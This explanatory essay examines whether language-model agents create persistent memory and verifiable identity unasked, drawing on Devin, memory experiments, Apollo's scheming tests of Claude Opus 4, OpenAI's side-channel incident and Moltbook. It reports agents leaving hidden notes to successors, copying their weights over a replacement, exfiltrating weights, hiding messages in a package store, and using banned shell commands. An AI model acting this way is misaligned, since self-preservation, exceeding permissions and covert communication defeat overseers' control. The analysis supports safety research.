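# Whether language-model agents acquire persistent memory and verifiable identity without being told to

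## What counts as memory, as identity and as acting without instruction

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a likely continuation. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open files, run commands and send messages as well as answer questions. By 2026 companies were running agents for hours or days at a time, often many at once, which created two practical problems. An agent that stops and restarts has no record of what it did before unless something outside it kept one, and an agent that receives a message that appears to come from another agent cannot tell who sent it. Engineers can deal with both problems by giving agents a place to keep notes and a way to prove who they are. The question here is whether agents build such things without being told to.

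The answer depends a good deal on what people mean by "memory", "identity" and "unasked". The same case can look startling or trivial under different definitions.

### A model that keeps nothing

At each call, a model with fixed parameters θ receives a text x and returns a probability distribution p_θ(y | x) over possible continuations y. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that every call therefore starts from scratch, and the model has only x to work from. Engineers call such a system stateless. Training shaped θ, which is why the model can write English or Python, but ordinary use doesn't change θ.

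The text x has a maximum size, the context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, describes the window as a "working memory" and gives its size as up to one million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters on average). The standing instructions, messages, tool results and the model's own output all count towards the limit. When the window fills, software can replace the older parts with a summary, and the run continues with less detail about how it began. A larger window only postpones this loss. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that large windows don't make outside storage obsolete, because even a longer window carries nothing from one session to the next.

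Chatbots seem to remember a conversation because software resends all of it with every message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to do this, and adds that they may write the earlier replies attributed to Claude themselves. So even within one conversation, a model's record of its own conduct is text that someone else supplies. A newer feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for the developer, but that storage is also outside the model, and a thread expires five minutes after the last request.

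The scaffold, which some writers call the harness, is the software that passes text to the model and carries out its tool requests. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) describes an agent as a language model inside a scaffold of prompts, memory modules and tools. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agents' memory, describes how the loop works. The scaffold fills the context window, and the model generates text until it requests a tool. The scaffold intercepts the request, runs the command, appends the result to the window and lets the model continue. A run is one continuous execution of this loop, from the first prompt until the agent stops or someone stops it.

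An agent can therefore store something only through a tool that somebody gave it, whether or not anybody meant the tool to serve as memory.

### Memory supplied and memory improvised

Persistent memory is text or data outside the context window that a later session, run or agent can read and act on. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, treats state that an agent writes but never reads as inert. By that standard, a summary that no later session opens does not count as memory. The survey also distinguishes persistence from continuous running. An agent that wakes once a day and reads its stored notes has persistence, but an agent that runs all day and resets between requests does not. Stored state, as the survey defines it, includes credentials and lists of open tasks as well as notes.

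Developers install much of the memory that agents use. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two examples in the coding agent Claude Code, instruction files that people write and notes that the model writes itself. The personal-agent program OpenClaw also comes with memory files. *Memorix* distinguishes rule files, which the runtime injects in full before the agent's loop begins, from ordinary files in the project folder, which enter the context window only if the agent opens them.

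At the other extreme, agents store information in something built for another purpose. OpenAI gave some of its agents access to Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, so they could install what they needed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents wrote notes into it and later encoded messages in directory names. Most cases fall between these extremes. A project folder exists to hold code, and an agent that saves a file of notes there departs only slightly from the folder's intended use.

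### Four things that pass for identity

Verifiable identity means a claim to be a particular agent that others can test, with a test that an impostor would fail. This excludes identity in the psychological sense, because a steady self-description gives another agent nothing to check. Perrier and Bennett measured how far an agent's description of itself drifts over repeated interactions, and in a later paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they warn that an agent can talk like a stable self without being organised like one. People conflate four things under the term "verifiable identity", and only some of them meet the standard.

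A name, or handle, does not count as verifiable identity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent in the OpenAI incident named itself PHASEONE10841 after its assigned task. Any other agent could have typed the same characters.

An account on a platform is somewhat better evidence of identity, since the platform checks a password or token before it lets anyone post. But this shows only that the poster has access to the account, which several agents, or an agent and its owner, may share. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared keys to a service and only 21.9% treat an agent as a party with its own identity. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) makes the related criticism that agents mostly hold "bearer" secrets, which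 work for anyone who has a copy.

A cryptographic key can prove authorship without any platform vouching for it. Linking the key to a person or organisation makes somebody answerable for what the key's holder does. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) rightly treat the key and the link as separate layers of their identity scheme, because an agent can obtain one without the other.

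### What a signature proves

Suppose agent A needs to tell other agents to stop work, and they need to know that the order comes from A. Agent A makes a key pair, which consists of a public key that it shares with everyone and a private key that it keeps secret. In RSA, one of the standard schemes, the public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key is a number d. In a toy example, n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. Agent A posts (33, 3) on a board that all the agents can read, and keeps 7 secret.

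Later A writes "hold". It computes a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if the message changes. Say the hash is 2. The signature is

2⁷ mod 33 = 128 mod 33 = 29,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. A posts "hold" together with 29. Agent B computes the hash of "hold" for itself, gets 2, and then applies A's public key to the signature:

29³ mod 33 = 24,389 mod 33 = 2.

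The numbers match, so B accepts the message. Had someone changed "hold" to "go", with a hash of 5, the calculation would still have returned 2 and B would have rejected it. (Anyone can work out d here by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11. A real n runs to hundreds of digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers of that size on today's computers.)

B, which otherwise sees only text on a board, has now learned that whoever holds the private key matching (33, 3) signed exactly this text. If another message passes the same check tomorrow, it comes from a holder of the same key. Ramil and colleagues stress that an attacker without the private key cannot forge the signature.

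There is also much that B has not learned:

- B does not know that the key was A's to begin with. An impostor could have posted its own public key under A's name. B needs a root of trust, some starting point that ties the key to A, and a board that anyone can edit makes a poor one.
- B does not know who runs A or what code A runs. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) starts from this weakness of key-based checks and proposes to repair it with biometric proof of the operator and a cryptographic proof of the program.
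- B does not know which model produced the word "hold". Agents on public blockchains usually keep the key in a wrapper around the model, as *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) points out, so an operator could swap the model and go on signing. That paper's remedy is to compute the model's weights from the private key itself.
- B does not know that there is only one A. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and copying a file that contains a key is easier still.
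- B does not know that the order is fresh, sensible or authorised. Someone could repost yesterday's "hold" with its perfectly valid signature, unless A had put a date or a serial number inside the signed text.

Identity also depends on memory in this example, because A must keep the 7. If A keeps it only in its context window, its next run cannot sign as A, but if A saves it on the shared board, every reader can. An identity that outlasts a single run therefore needs storage that is persistent and private. That condition is hard to meet for agents that share everything they write, and it bears directly on the signatures OpenAI's agents came to use in July 2026.

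Proof of authorship establishes responsibility only if someone adds another signed statement. For example, a company might sign the sentence "the key (33, 3) acts for us until Friday and may pause jobs", and B could check that signature against a company key it already trusts. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, describes how an investigator could follow such statements from an act back to a master key and the human behind it, without settling whether "the same" agent persisted in between. Otsuka and colleagues find no standard in use for checking delegation that passes from one agent to another and then to a third. An agent can generate a key pair alone in under a second, which is enough to establish authorship, but it needs a human to establish responsibility because it cannot honestly produce the company's signature.

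### Who asked, and who supplied the means

Reports of surprising agents often leave out what the agents had in their prompts. Four grades help to sort the cases.

- **Instructed:** the prompt or the scaffold orders the behaviour. With Anthropic's *Memory tool* switched on, the system adds an order to look at the memory directory before doing anything else, to record progress, and to "ASSUME INTERRUPTION". Notes under these conditions show that the model follows orders.
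- **Encouraged:** nobody orders it, but the agent's role or its default files point that way. A file that describes the agent as a lasting character with a history would be enough.
- **Unasked:** neither the orders nor the role point to it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports in Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the new model treated the file system as its memory "without prompting".
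- **Against the setup:** the designers meant to prevent it. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments where its agents found ways to communicate.

Each grade applies to a behaviour, so one agent can receive several. An agent that left a private note in Artifactory used the service in a way nobody intended. When another agent read the note and replied, the exchange also broke the isolation between agents.

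The line between encouraged and unasked is less clear than the list suggests, as Cognition's observation shows. Its grade depends on the company's own account of its prompts, which are not in its post. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also one of only two models that automatically receive reports of how much of the context window remains, updated after every tool call. Cognition saw more note-taking as the window ran out. If Devin's model was receiving those reports, it was getting regular reminders that space was short, even though nobody had told it to take notes.

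Each case also raises the separate question of who supplied the storage or the identity scheme. The answer can vary independently of the grade. An agent may write unasked in a folder that a developer provided, or it may be told to remember something and invent its own hiding place for it. A platform may issue accounts to agents that never sought them, while an agent that generates a key pair has set up its own identity scheme, though it did so with free software and decades-old mathematics that people developed.

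### Unasked is not untrained

An agent may do something unasked because it learned to in training, so "unasked" does not mean "spontaneous". Models learn from human text, which is full of change logs, handover notes and signed software releases. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning, which means scoring a model's attempts at tasks and adjusting it so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. If attempts with good notes survive interruptions and score better, the model learns to take notes even if no prompt mentions them, and it can learn teamwork in the same way.

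Both companies explain their own cases this way. Cognition inferred from the notes that Anthropic had trained the model to write its state to files. OpenAI trains some agents to delegate work to one another, and believes that contact through side channels began as a generalisation from that training. Its monitors also found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the incident. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Cognition was looking at another company's model from outside. OpenAI's post describes no comparison with a model trained without multi-agent tasks, and the rate could have risen partly because the model was getting better at finding channels.

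"Unasked" means only that no instruction in a particular run called for the behaviour. This still matters to the people in charge of the run, because they would not have expected the behaviour from reading the prompt.

### Notes for the task and notes for survival

An agent might keep memory to finish its task or to go on existing. The second possibility is the one that alarms people, but the file on disk may look the same in both cases. A list of completed steps helps a successor finish the job. A script that restarts the agent also does this, but it keeps the agent running as well.

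The documented reasons mostly concern the task. Anthropic warns the model in its instruction about losing progress. In the OpenAI incident, Wijk and colleagues found agents so preoccupied with getting past an automated scorer that some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts. Several crashed or ended their own runs while supplying information to the rest. This behavior counts against a drive for survival but does not rule one out, because the agents that recruited volunteers looked for those with little of their budget left, which had little to lose.

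Better evidence of why an agent keeps notes would come from situations where finishing the task and continuing to exist call for different behavior. An agent that keeps notes only for its task should stop adding to them when the task is done, and should accept being shut down if another agent can take over the work. One that keeps them in order to continue existing should go on protecting its files and keys after they have no other use. Without such evidence, a "resume here" note doesn't show which purpose the agent has, because an agent with unfinished work has a reason to stay running whether or not it values its own existence.

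## Single agents that write notes for themselves

A coding agent working alone is the simplest place to look for memory that an agent creates unprompted. It can edit its project files, so it can leave notes for its next session without being told to. Cognition described one such agent in September 2025, after rebuilding Devin around Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The notes in Devin's project folders

The model often wrote summaries of its progress to files such as CHANGELOG.md and SUMMARY.md, partly for the user and, in Cognition's interpretation, partly for its own later use. It did not use CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which many coding scaffolds load automatically, so a later session would have had to open the notes itself. Cognition doesn't report how often that happened.

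Cognition had hoped to replace part of its own memory system with the model's notes, but the notes were not detailed enough. The model sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on the notes alone. In some sessions the agent spent more tokens writing summaries than solving the problem. Even when engineers explicitly told it to use its notes, it performed worse than it did with the existing system.

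A shortage of space seems to have encouraged the notes, but Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated how much of its context window was left. It rushed to finish when it estimated that the window was nearly full. The engineers stopped the rushing by enabling a window of one million tokens and capping use at 200,000. If the same misjudgement caused the notes, this change should have reduced them too. Counting the notes before and after would have been an easy test, but Cognition doesn't report a count.

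All of this is Cognition's observation of its own product, reported without the number of sessions or a comparison between prompts. It is decent evidence that the behaviour occurs, since Cognition had little to gain from describing notes that weren't good enough to use, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often agents decide to write notes for themselves. It examined 557 real coding sessions with several different agents and found 3,033 operations on documentation, of which 25.1% involved agents' working notes, such as plans, brainstorms and verification logs. That is about 760 of nearly 95,000 recorded events, or less than 1%. The figure is rough, because a language model did much of the sorting and no human checked it. Gao and Chen also chose not to record the purpose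 of each operation, because a log of tool calls can't reveal it. Their count therefore mixes notes that users asked for with notes that agents decided to write.

### Notes that the scaffold orders

Many products include instructions for the model to keep notes. A developer can turn on Anthropic's memory tool with a single line of configuration, and Anthropic's servers then add instructions to check the memory directory and record progress to the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the context window. The tool's description also includes an instruction for Claude to keep the directory organised.

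The model is therefore instructed both to read and to write the notes, and it decides only what to put in them. But a developer who had read only their own prompt could easily mistake the notes for spontaneous behaviour.

Researchers who study agent memory tend to instruct agents to keep notes. The prompt in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) tells the agent that its reasoning will disappear after each response and that it should save anything it expects to need. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the experimenters provided two memory files with headers on how to use them, including the advice "Your memory is precious". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces workspace instructions to write everything down, because files survive a restart and "mental notes" don't. These set-ups can't show whether an agent would have started keeping notes by itself.

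*The Memory Trap* (2026) tested how notes affect an agent once it has them. It compared models with no memory, models with the raw transcript of earlier harmless interactions, and models with notes they had written themselves about those interactions. Every model took more unsafe actions with notes than with no memory. The rate with notes ranged from about 5% for Claude Fable 5 to about 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Raw transcripts produced lower rates than notes in 57 of 58 comparisons, so the problem seems to come more from how the model writes up its history than from having one. When an interaction concerned priorities, for example, a judge classed between 77% and 99% of each model's notes as standing goals. Devin's notes had a milder form of the same fault, where a paraphrase kept the gist but dropped the detail that limited it.

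### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

To test whether agents keep notes without being told to, an experiment would give them somewhere to store text, never mention memory in the prompts, and count how often they wrote notes and how often later sessions opened them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, came closest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, had to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source project. In five of the runs, the agent had memory tools that worked and an empty store, and the instruction files in its workspace mentioned memory 32 times. Saha reports 0–1 voluntary memory writes across those five runs. In another run, the store already held four notes relevant to the task, and the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns.

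These agents had more encouragement than Devin but wrote almost nothing, likely in part because they could manage without notes. In all twelve graded runs, the context window filled at least once and Claude Code replaced the older text with a summary, yet every run passed its tests. Devin also had a summariser, so this can't be the whole explanation. The models and tasks differed too, and Saha was looking at the use of dedicated memory tools, so might not have counted a SUMMARY.md in the project folder.

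Three further runs had no memory store or memory tools, so they are the closest match to the missing experiment, though not an exact one, because Claude Code has its own automatic memory feature. Saha reports their tool calls, cost and time, but not the number of note files. Someone could still count those from the public transcripts.

Saha then gave a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, a task it would fail if it forgot earlier facts. The agent had to audit 64 files, and as its context window filled, the software summarised its contents 108 times. Near the start, the agent saw ten invented facts in a file that Saha's test program deleted straight afterwards, and it had to include them in its report at the end. The facts were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries, but the agent reported all ten. It had searched the session logs that Claude Code keeps, using shell commands even though the prompt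 for every phase banned them.

The agent saved nothing while the facts were in front of it, and the scaffold had made the record it later found. Saha is therefore too generous in describing this as an agent building the memory that its scaffold had denied it. On the grades used here, the recall was instructed, because the prompt asked for the facts, and the route was against the setup. The run does show that an agent can use a log as memory even though nobody offered it for that purpose, so removing the memory tools does not necessarily remove the memory.

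In a companion run, Saha's software put the ten facts back into the context window after every summary, 138 times in all. This agent tried to save notes 11 times and looked up stored ones nine times. Seeing stored notes may have reminded it that it could save more, which would mean the scaffold prompted it without an explicit instruction. Even with the notes, the agent gradually lost its place in the audit over successive summaries and ended up working on a "Phase 52" of a sixteen-phase job.

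Each of these two conditions had only one run. Saha also wrote the memory software being tested, which is more useful if agents can't be relied on to take notes for themselves. The results give reason to doubt that agents always take notes without being asked, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents do.

### Notes to future instances of Claude Opus 4

The main evidence for notes that serve self-preservation comes from two documents about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the system card, a report on the model's testing, in May 2025. Apollo Research published *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* that June. Scheming here means covertly pursuing a goal against the developers' wishes. Anthropic had hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception in an early snapshot, a copy of the model from before training was complete.

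Apollo's summary in the system card lists attempts to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents, and leave "hidden notes to future instances of itself", all to undermine the developers' intentions. It adds that these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

According to Anthropic, most of the prompts told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none asked for a helpful and honest assistant. The snapshot also deferred to harmful instructions in the system prompt, a serious fault that Anthropic had not yet corrected. Anthropic believes this fault explains most, but not all, of Apollo's findings. The system card contains no results from the same tests on the released model. Anthropic inferred from similar scenarios that the released model behaved roughly like other deployed models.

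Apollo Research published the missing comparison a month later, and it is less reassuring. Apollo's two main kinds of prompt both stated a goal, but only one added a strong push, such as "Nothing else matters". With the push, the released model schemed about as often as the snapshot. Without it, the rate fell by roughly half but was still higher than for any of the Claude Sonnet models. These rates cover all kinds of scheming across seven tasks. Apollo reports that both versions "very regularly" left notes to give a successor the context to keep following their goal, but it gives no count and doesn't separate the notes by type of prompt.

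In one of its transcripts, Claude Opus 4 arranged for its own model file to sit where a replacement should have gone, and checked the file's size to make sure. It then wrote a document for the "new" model, "which is actually still me". The document dealt only with content moderation, recommending real names for users, approval of comments before publication, and fact-checking by experts. An agent whose only goal was to continue existing could have stopped once the copy was in place. Claude Opus 4 needed the note because the copy would start with no record of the original's goal. The note therefore served that goal, and the copying probably did too.

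The setup did much to invite this. The testers provided a goal, a successor with a different purpose, and access to the server where the successor would run, but they did not tell the model to leave notes. Still, a model that is told to secure a long-term result no matter what, and then learns that it is about to be replaced, has an obvious reason to write to its successor. Notes written under that strong prompt count as encouraged. Any written when the prompt only stated a goal would be closer to spontaneous, although the testers still created the opportunity. Apollo Research concedes that these tests mix up what a model can do with what it is inclined to do. Its one clean test of inclination, which gave the model no goal, measured deliberate underperformance rather than note-writing.

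Anthropic's own tests add two cases. In one, which Anthropic describes as "stretching the limits of plausibility", Claude Opus 4 found evidence that its makers were about to retrain it for a mercenary group. It sent a copy of its weights to an outside organisation, then wrote a log explaining why to "future instances" and signed it "Claude instance #7433". The signature gave the writer a handle, but a later instance that opened the log would have had no way to check who wrote it.

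In the other case, the testers told Claude Opus 4 that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, and pointed it to a file of notes on its "previous efforts", which had never taken place. The model read the file and carried on with the escape without asking whether it should. Anthropic attributes this to the model deferring too much to the user, who in the scenario is a past instance of the model. Anyone who can write to the file can steer an agent that trusts its notes in this way, even if the agent would rarely start such an attempt itself.

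### Agents with memory and no task

Apollo's scenarios can't show whether an agent was trying to finish its task or to continue, because continuing helped it finish. Removing the task should help distinguish these aims. Szeider (2025) did this in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, running each of six models three times for ten cycles. The agents could only store and search memories and send messages to a human operator. Szeider told them in the system prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted.

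The prompt also told the agents that they maintained a database of memories across cycles, and that their final response in each cycle was a private note to themselves. The study can therefore show how agents use memory, but not whether they would build it.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agents invented projects and worked through them. One o3 agent, for example, designed and coded a variant of an algorithm based on ant colonies. In four, the agents ran experiments on themselves, and in the other seven they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

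| Model | Pattern in its three runs | Memory operations | Entries at the end | Characters written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | projects in all three | 34.7 | 20.7 | 22,800 |
| o3 | projects in all three | 20.3 | 10.7 | 19,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | philosophy in all three | 38.7 | 31.7 | 22,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | self-experiments in two, philosophy in one | 30.7 | 23.3 | 13,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | philosophy in two, self-experiments in one | 32.0 | 14.7 | 11,600 |
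| Grok 4 | one of each | 16.0 | 5.7 | 2,300 |

Every model used the store, but Claude Opus 4.1 kept more than five times as many entries as Grok 4 under the same prompt. Telling an agent that it has a memory evidently doesn't determine how much it will save. Some agents also reread what they had saved. One Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its stored description of itself.

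Szeider set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, between 0 and 0.2. At settings that low, three runs of one model from the same prompt should resemble one another, so the steadiness of the patterns is less impressive than it looks. It is more surprising that Grok 4, at a temperature of 0, behaved differently in each of its three runs.

No agent in any of the 18 runs tried to persist beyond its session, asked for more capabilities, or complained about existing in cycles. This is some evidence that the agents did not value their own continuation, since they had no task to distract them from pursuing it. The evidence is weak because they had no file system, no network and no way of starting a process, so they could not have extended their own runs. They could have asked the operator to keep them running, and none did, but Szeider's prompt gave them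 no reason to think anyone was about to stop them.

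## Agents given memory files and accounts: Moltbook and the Agents of Chaos study

Szeider's agents could store memories, but they could write only to one operator. By February 2026, tens of thousands of agents had memory files and accounts on shared platforms, and they regularly received messages from strangers, so a way to check who was writing was much more useful to them. Many ran on OpenClaw, a free program that anyone could install at home.

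### OpenClaw's files and timer

OpenClaw connects a language model of the owner's choice to a computer, messaging apps and a folder of text files. On first launch, a short dialogue prompts the owner to name the agent and give it a personality. OpenClaw saves the answers in the folder and from then on copies several of the files into the model's context window on every turn. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what each of these files holds.

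| File | Contents | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | operating instructions | OpenClaw copies it in on every turn |
| SOUL.md | persona, tone and limits | every turn |
| IDENTITY.md | name and self-description | every turn |
| HEARTBEAT.md | checklist for scheduled wake-ups | every turn |
| MEMORY.md | lasting facts, preferences and decisions | every turn, but only in private sessions |
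| Daily logs | running notes | the agent opens them, apparently because its default instructions tell it to |

The agent can edit all of these, including its own operating instructions. Lewis (2026) observes in *Autoreflection* that OpenClaw turns identity and memory, which people usually picture as internal, into editable files. An attacker who gets the agent to read the right text may be able to make it rewrite those files.

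OpenClaw also prompts the agent to use its memory. When the context window is nearly full, the software runs an extra turn telling the agent to save anything important before it summarises the older text. Much of an OpenClaw agent's note-taking is therefore instructed, as it is with Anthropic's memory tool. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, with an instruction to work through its checklist. The agent can also schedule other jobs for set times.

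### An account with an owner behind it

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026. People could read it, but its rules allowed only agents to post. To join, an agent read an instruction file on the site, registered itself and received a claim link. It sent the link to its owner, who posted a verification message on Twitter. Moltbook then activated the account, and the agent could post using a secret token.

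This tied the account to somebody's public profile. But the platform and the owner supplied the identity, and the agent started the process because the instruction file told it to. The owner's message showed only that a person vouched for the account, and anyone with the token could post from it.

Researchers at the security company Wiz soon found an open database containing 1.5 million of the tokens, along with 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media that found the exposed system let people post as any agent. It also cites Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million registered agents. It is unclear how often anyone used the leak to impersonate an agent, and readers would have had no way to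 tell which posts were affected.

Signatures could have limited the damage, because a leaked list of public keys would not have let anyone sign as an agent. Moltbook didn't offer signatures, though an agent could still have put one in the text of its posts.

The site went offline for about 44 hours and reset all the tokens. The platform's rules allowed only AI agents to post, but its checks couldn't enforce this. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes posting as restricted to "verified AI agents".

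### What the agents wrote and what they built

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as the first large-scale study of Moltbook, analysed nine days of public records covering 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. About 29% of posts used terms such as "consciousness" or "autonomy". Memory was also part of the doctrine of Crustafarianism, a joke religion in which believers persist through backups of SOUL.md.

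Zhang and colleagues divided agents into four groups by how much identity language they used. The group that used the most interacted with 38% fewer partners than the group below it. Across the site, 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions.

A separate network analysis found that Moltbook looked much like a human platform in any single snapshot, but its communities reshuffled almost completely overnight, with an overlap score of 0.0015 (1 would mean no change). It concluded that the agents had not developed the durable social memory that holds human communities together.

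That describes the network well enough but reveals little about what individual agents remembered. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts came from an agent answering a new post in its feed. An agent that answers whatever is in its feed will deal with different accounts each day, even if its MEMORY.md lists everyone it has ever met. Those files were on owners' computers, so researchers studying public posts could not read them.

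Some posts describe practical trouble with memory and identity. In one of the most popular early posts, an agent complained in Chinese about losing information when its context was summarised. It said it had forgotten its first Moltbook account and registered a second. Another agent, Pith, wrote that its owner had switched it from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, a model from a different company, while its memories stayed the same. An agent called Ely described a "sister" on another computer that ran from the same personality file, SOUL.md. If these posts are true, a reader who saw only an account name could not tell whether the agent had a second account, had changed models or shared its personality file with another agent.

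The agents sometimes asked each other for evidence. When one called Emma described an experience from "last year", others doubted it, because OpenClaw was only weeks old. Emma replied with a link to an eight-month-old Reddit post that described the same experience and named the assistant as Emma. This made the story more plausible, but an impostor could have found and linked the same public post.

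An agent called eudaemon_0 made the most developed proposal. It warned that agents were downloading "skills", files of instructions, without knowing who wrote them. Another agent had reportedly scanned 286 skills and found one that stole passwords and keys. eudaemon_0 proposed signed skills and chains of vouching modelled on the *isnad*, the list of transmitters that Islamic scholars use to judge whether a saying is authentic. It asked who would help build this.

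Lewis makes the stronger claim that agents reused these chains as security protocols for vetting skills and authenticating memory. But Lewis's evidence is mainly what agents wrote, which doesn't show that anyone ran the checks they described. The scan is more concrete, but it tested files for malicious instructions and would not have established which agent wrote the files.

One apparent example of agent-built verification was fake. Platformer reports that a popular screenshot showed a test that asked users to prove they were bots by clicking a button 10,000 times in under a second. Even a real version would have shown only that the user was a program, not which one.

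### How much of it was people

Posts about memory are evidence of what agents do unasked only if agents chose to write them, and Li tried to measure how often people were involved. The method relies on OpenClaw's timer. An agent that posts when the timer wakes it should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while a person who prompts it at odd moments should make the gaps uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

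CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the gaps spread around the average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.18. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.4.

Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Most of the 55,932 agents in the dataset posted too little to classify.

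The lower threshold probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose a timer wakes an agent every four hours and the agent posts with probability p each time. The gaps between posts then have a CoV of √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. An agent that posted at half of its wake-ups would have a CoV of about 0.71 and be classed as ambiguous, even if no human had intervened.

In this simple model the score never passes 1, so the upper threshold looks safer. But a software fault can also push an agent over it. An agent that left 20 gaps of four hours and then one of two days would score about 1.5. In the same month, Shapira and colleagues found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run.

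Li's attempts to validate the method are inconclusive. Promotional language and the characteristics of owners' Twitter accounts were not significantly associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that the measures capture different kinds of human involvement, but we would expect the same result if timing were a poor measure of human involvement.

That leaves the shutdown as the main test. Li reports that irregular accounts returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but the same paper also says that timer-driven agents resumed "before human operators re-engaged". The first claim fits better with a reset that required every owner to reconnect their agent. Even so, it would support the method only weakly, because owners who reconnect quickly may simply be more attentive.

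Li's best-known result is that none of six viral themes, including consciousness and Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account. However, Li could classify the timing of only four originators. If those four were drawn at random from the classified accounts, the chance that none would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%. The result is therefore weak evidence that people started the themes.

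The evidence of human involvement is better for the site's activity as a whole. Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, nearly all of them on one day, and often seconds apart on the same post. Three of those accounts, SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in Zhang and colleagues' study, all calling for agents to awaken or become autonomous. Zhang and colleagues treat these posts as attacks that manipulate other agents. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the most visible talk of liberation came from a coordinated script.

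Activity also peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which Zhang and colleagues take as indirect evidence that people ran most of the agents interactively. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of identity claims on Moltbook, did not check that every account was non-human and had no comparable sample of human posts. Without that sample, it could not separate habits specific to agents from the way people discuss AI online.

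Some of the identity talk probably did come from the models. Platformer notes that the blogger Scott Alexander connected his own agent to the site and got posts much like the others. Claude models also have a documented tendency to drift towards the topic of consciousness when they talk to one another. But writing about memory doesn't show that a model tends to build it, and the agents on Moltbook had already been given memory files and accounts.

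Even perfect timing data would not show what an owner had asked an agent to do. Ash, an agent in the Agents of Chaos study, published a long Moltbook post headed "Nuclear options work". Its owner had asked it to summarise the previous day and post about it, though the post reads as if Ash had decided to tell its own story. Only the researchers could have known about the request, because they owned the agent.

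### Three agents and 707 edits

Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines in February 2026. Four, including Ash and Flux, used Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, a Discord server and unrestricted use of the command line. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to confuse, trick and break them.

*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (Agents of Chaos, 2026), the project's interactive dashboard, covers Ash, Doug and Mira over a longer period of 22 days. It counts 335 sessions and 707 edits to text files, including 71 to MEMORY.md, the long-term memory file. (The introduction describes the 707 as files, but the counter and chart show edits.) That averages about two edits per session, and about one edit to MEMORY.md every five sessions.

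These totals don't show how often the agents took notes unasked, because they include notes that the software prompted and notes that people requested. One researcher, for example, asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, and each kept a file on her that grew with every exchange. Neither told its owner about the storage this used.

According to the dashboard, no researcher asked for some of the agents' writing. Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, Doug and Mira wrote a long essay on how autonomous agents think, and Doug designed a protocol for communication between agents that it called "The Callosum". The protocol is described only as a proposal. Even if no one asked for this work, the agents' files already described them as autonomous characters with names and histories, which may have encouraged it.

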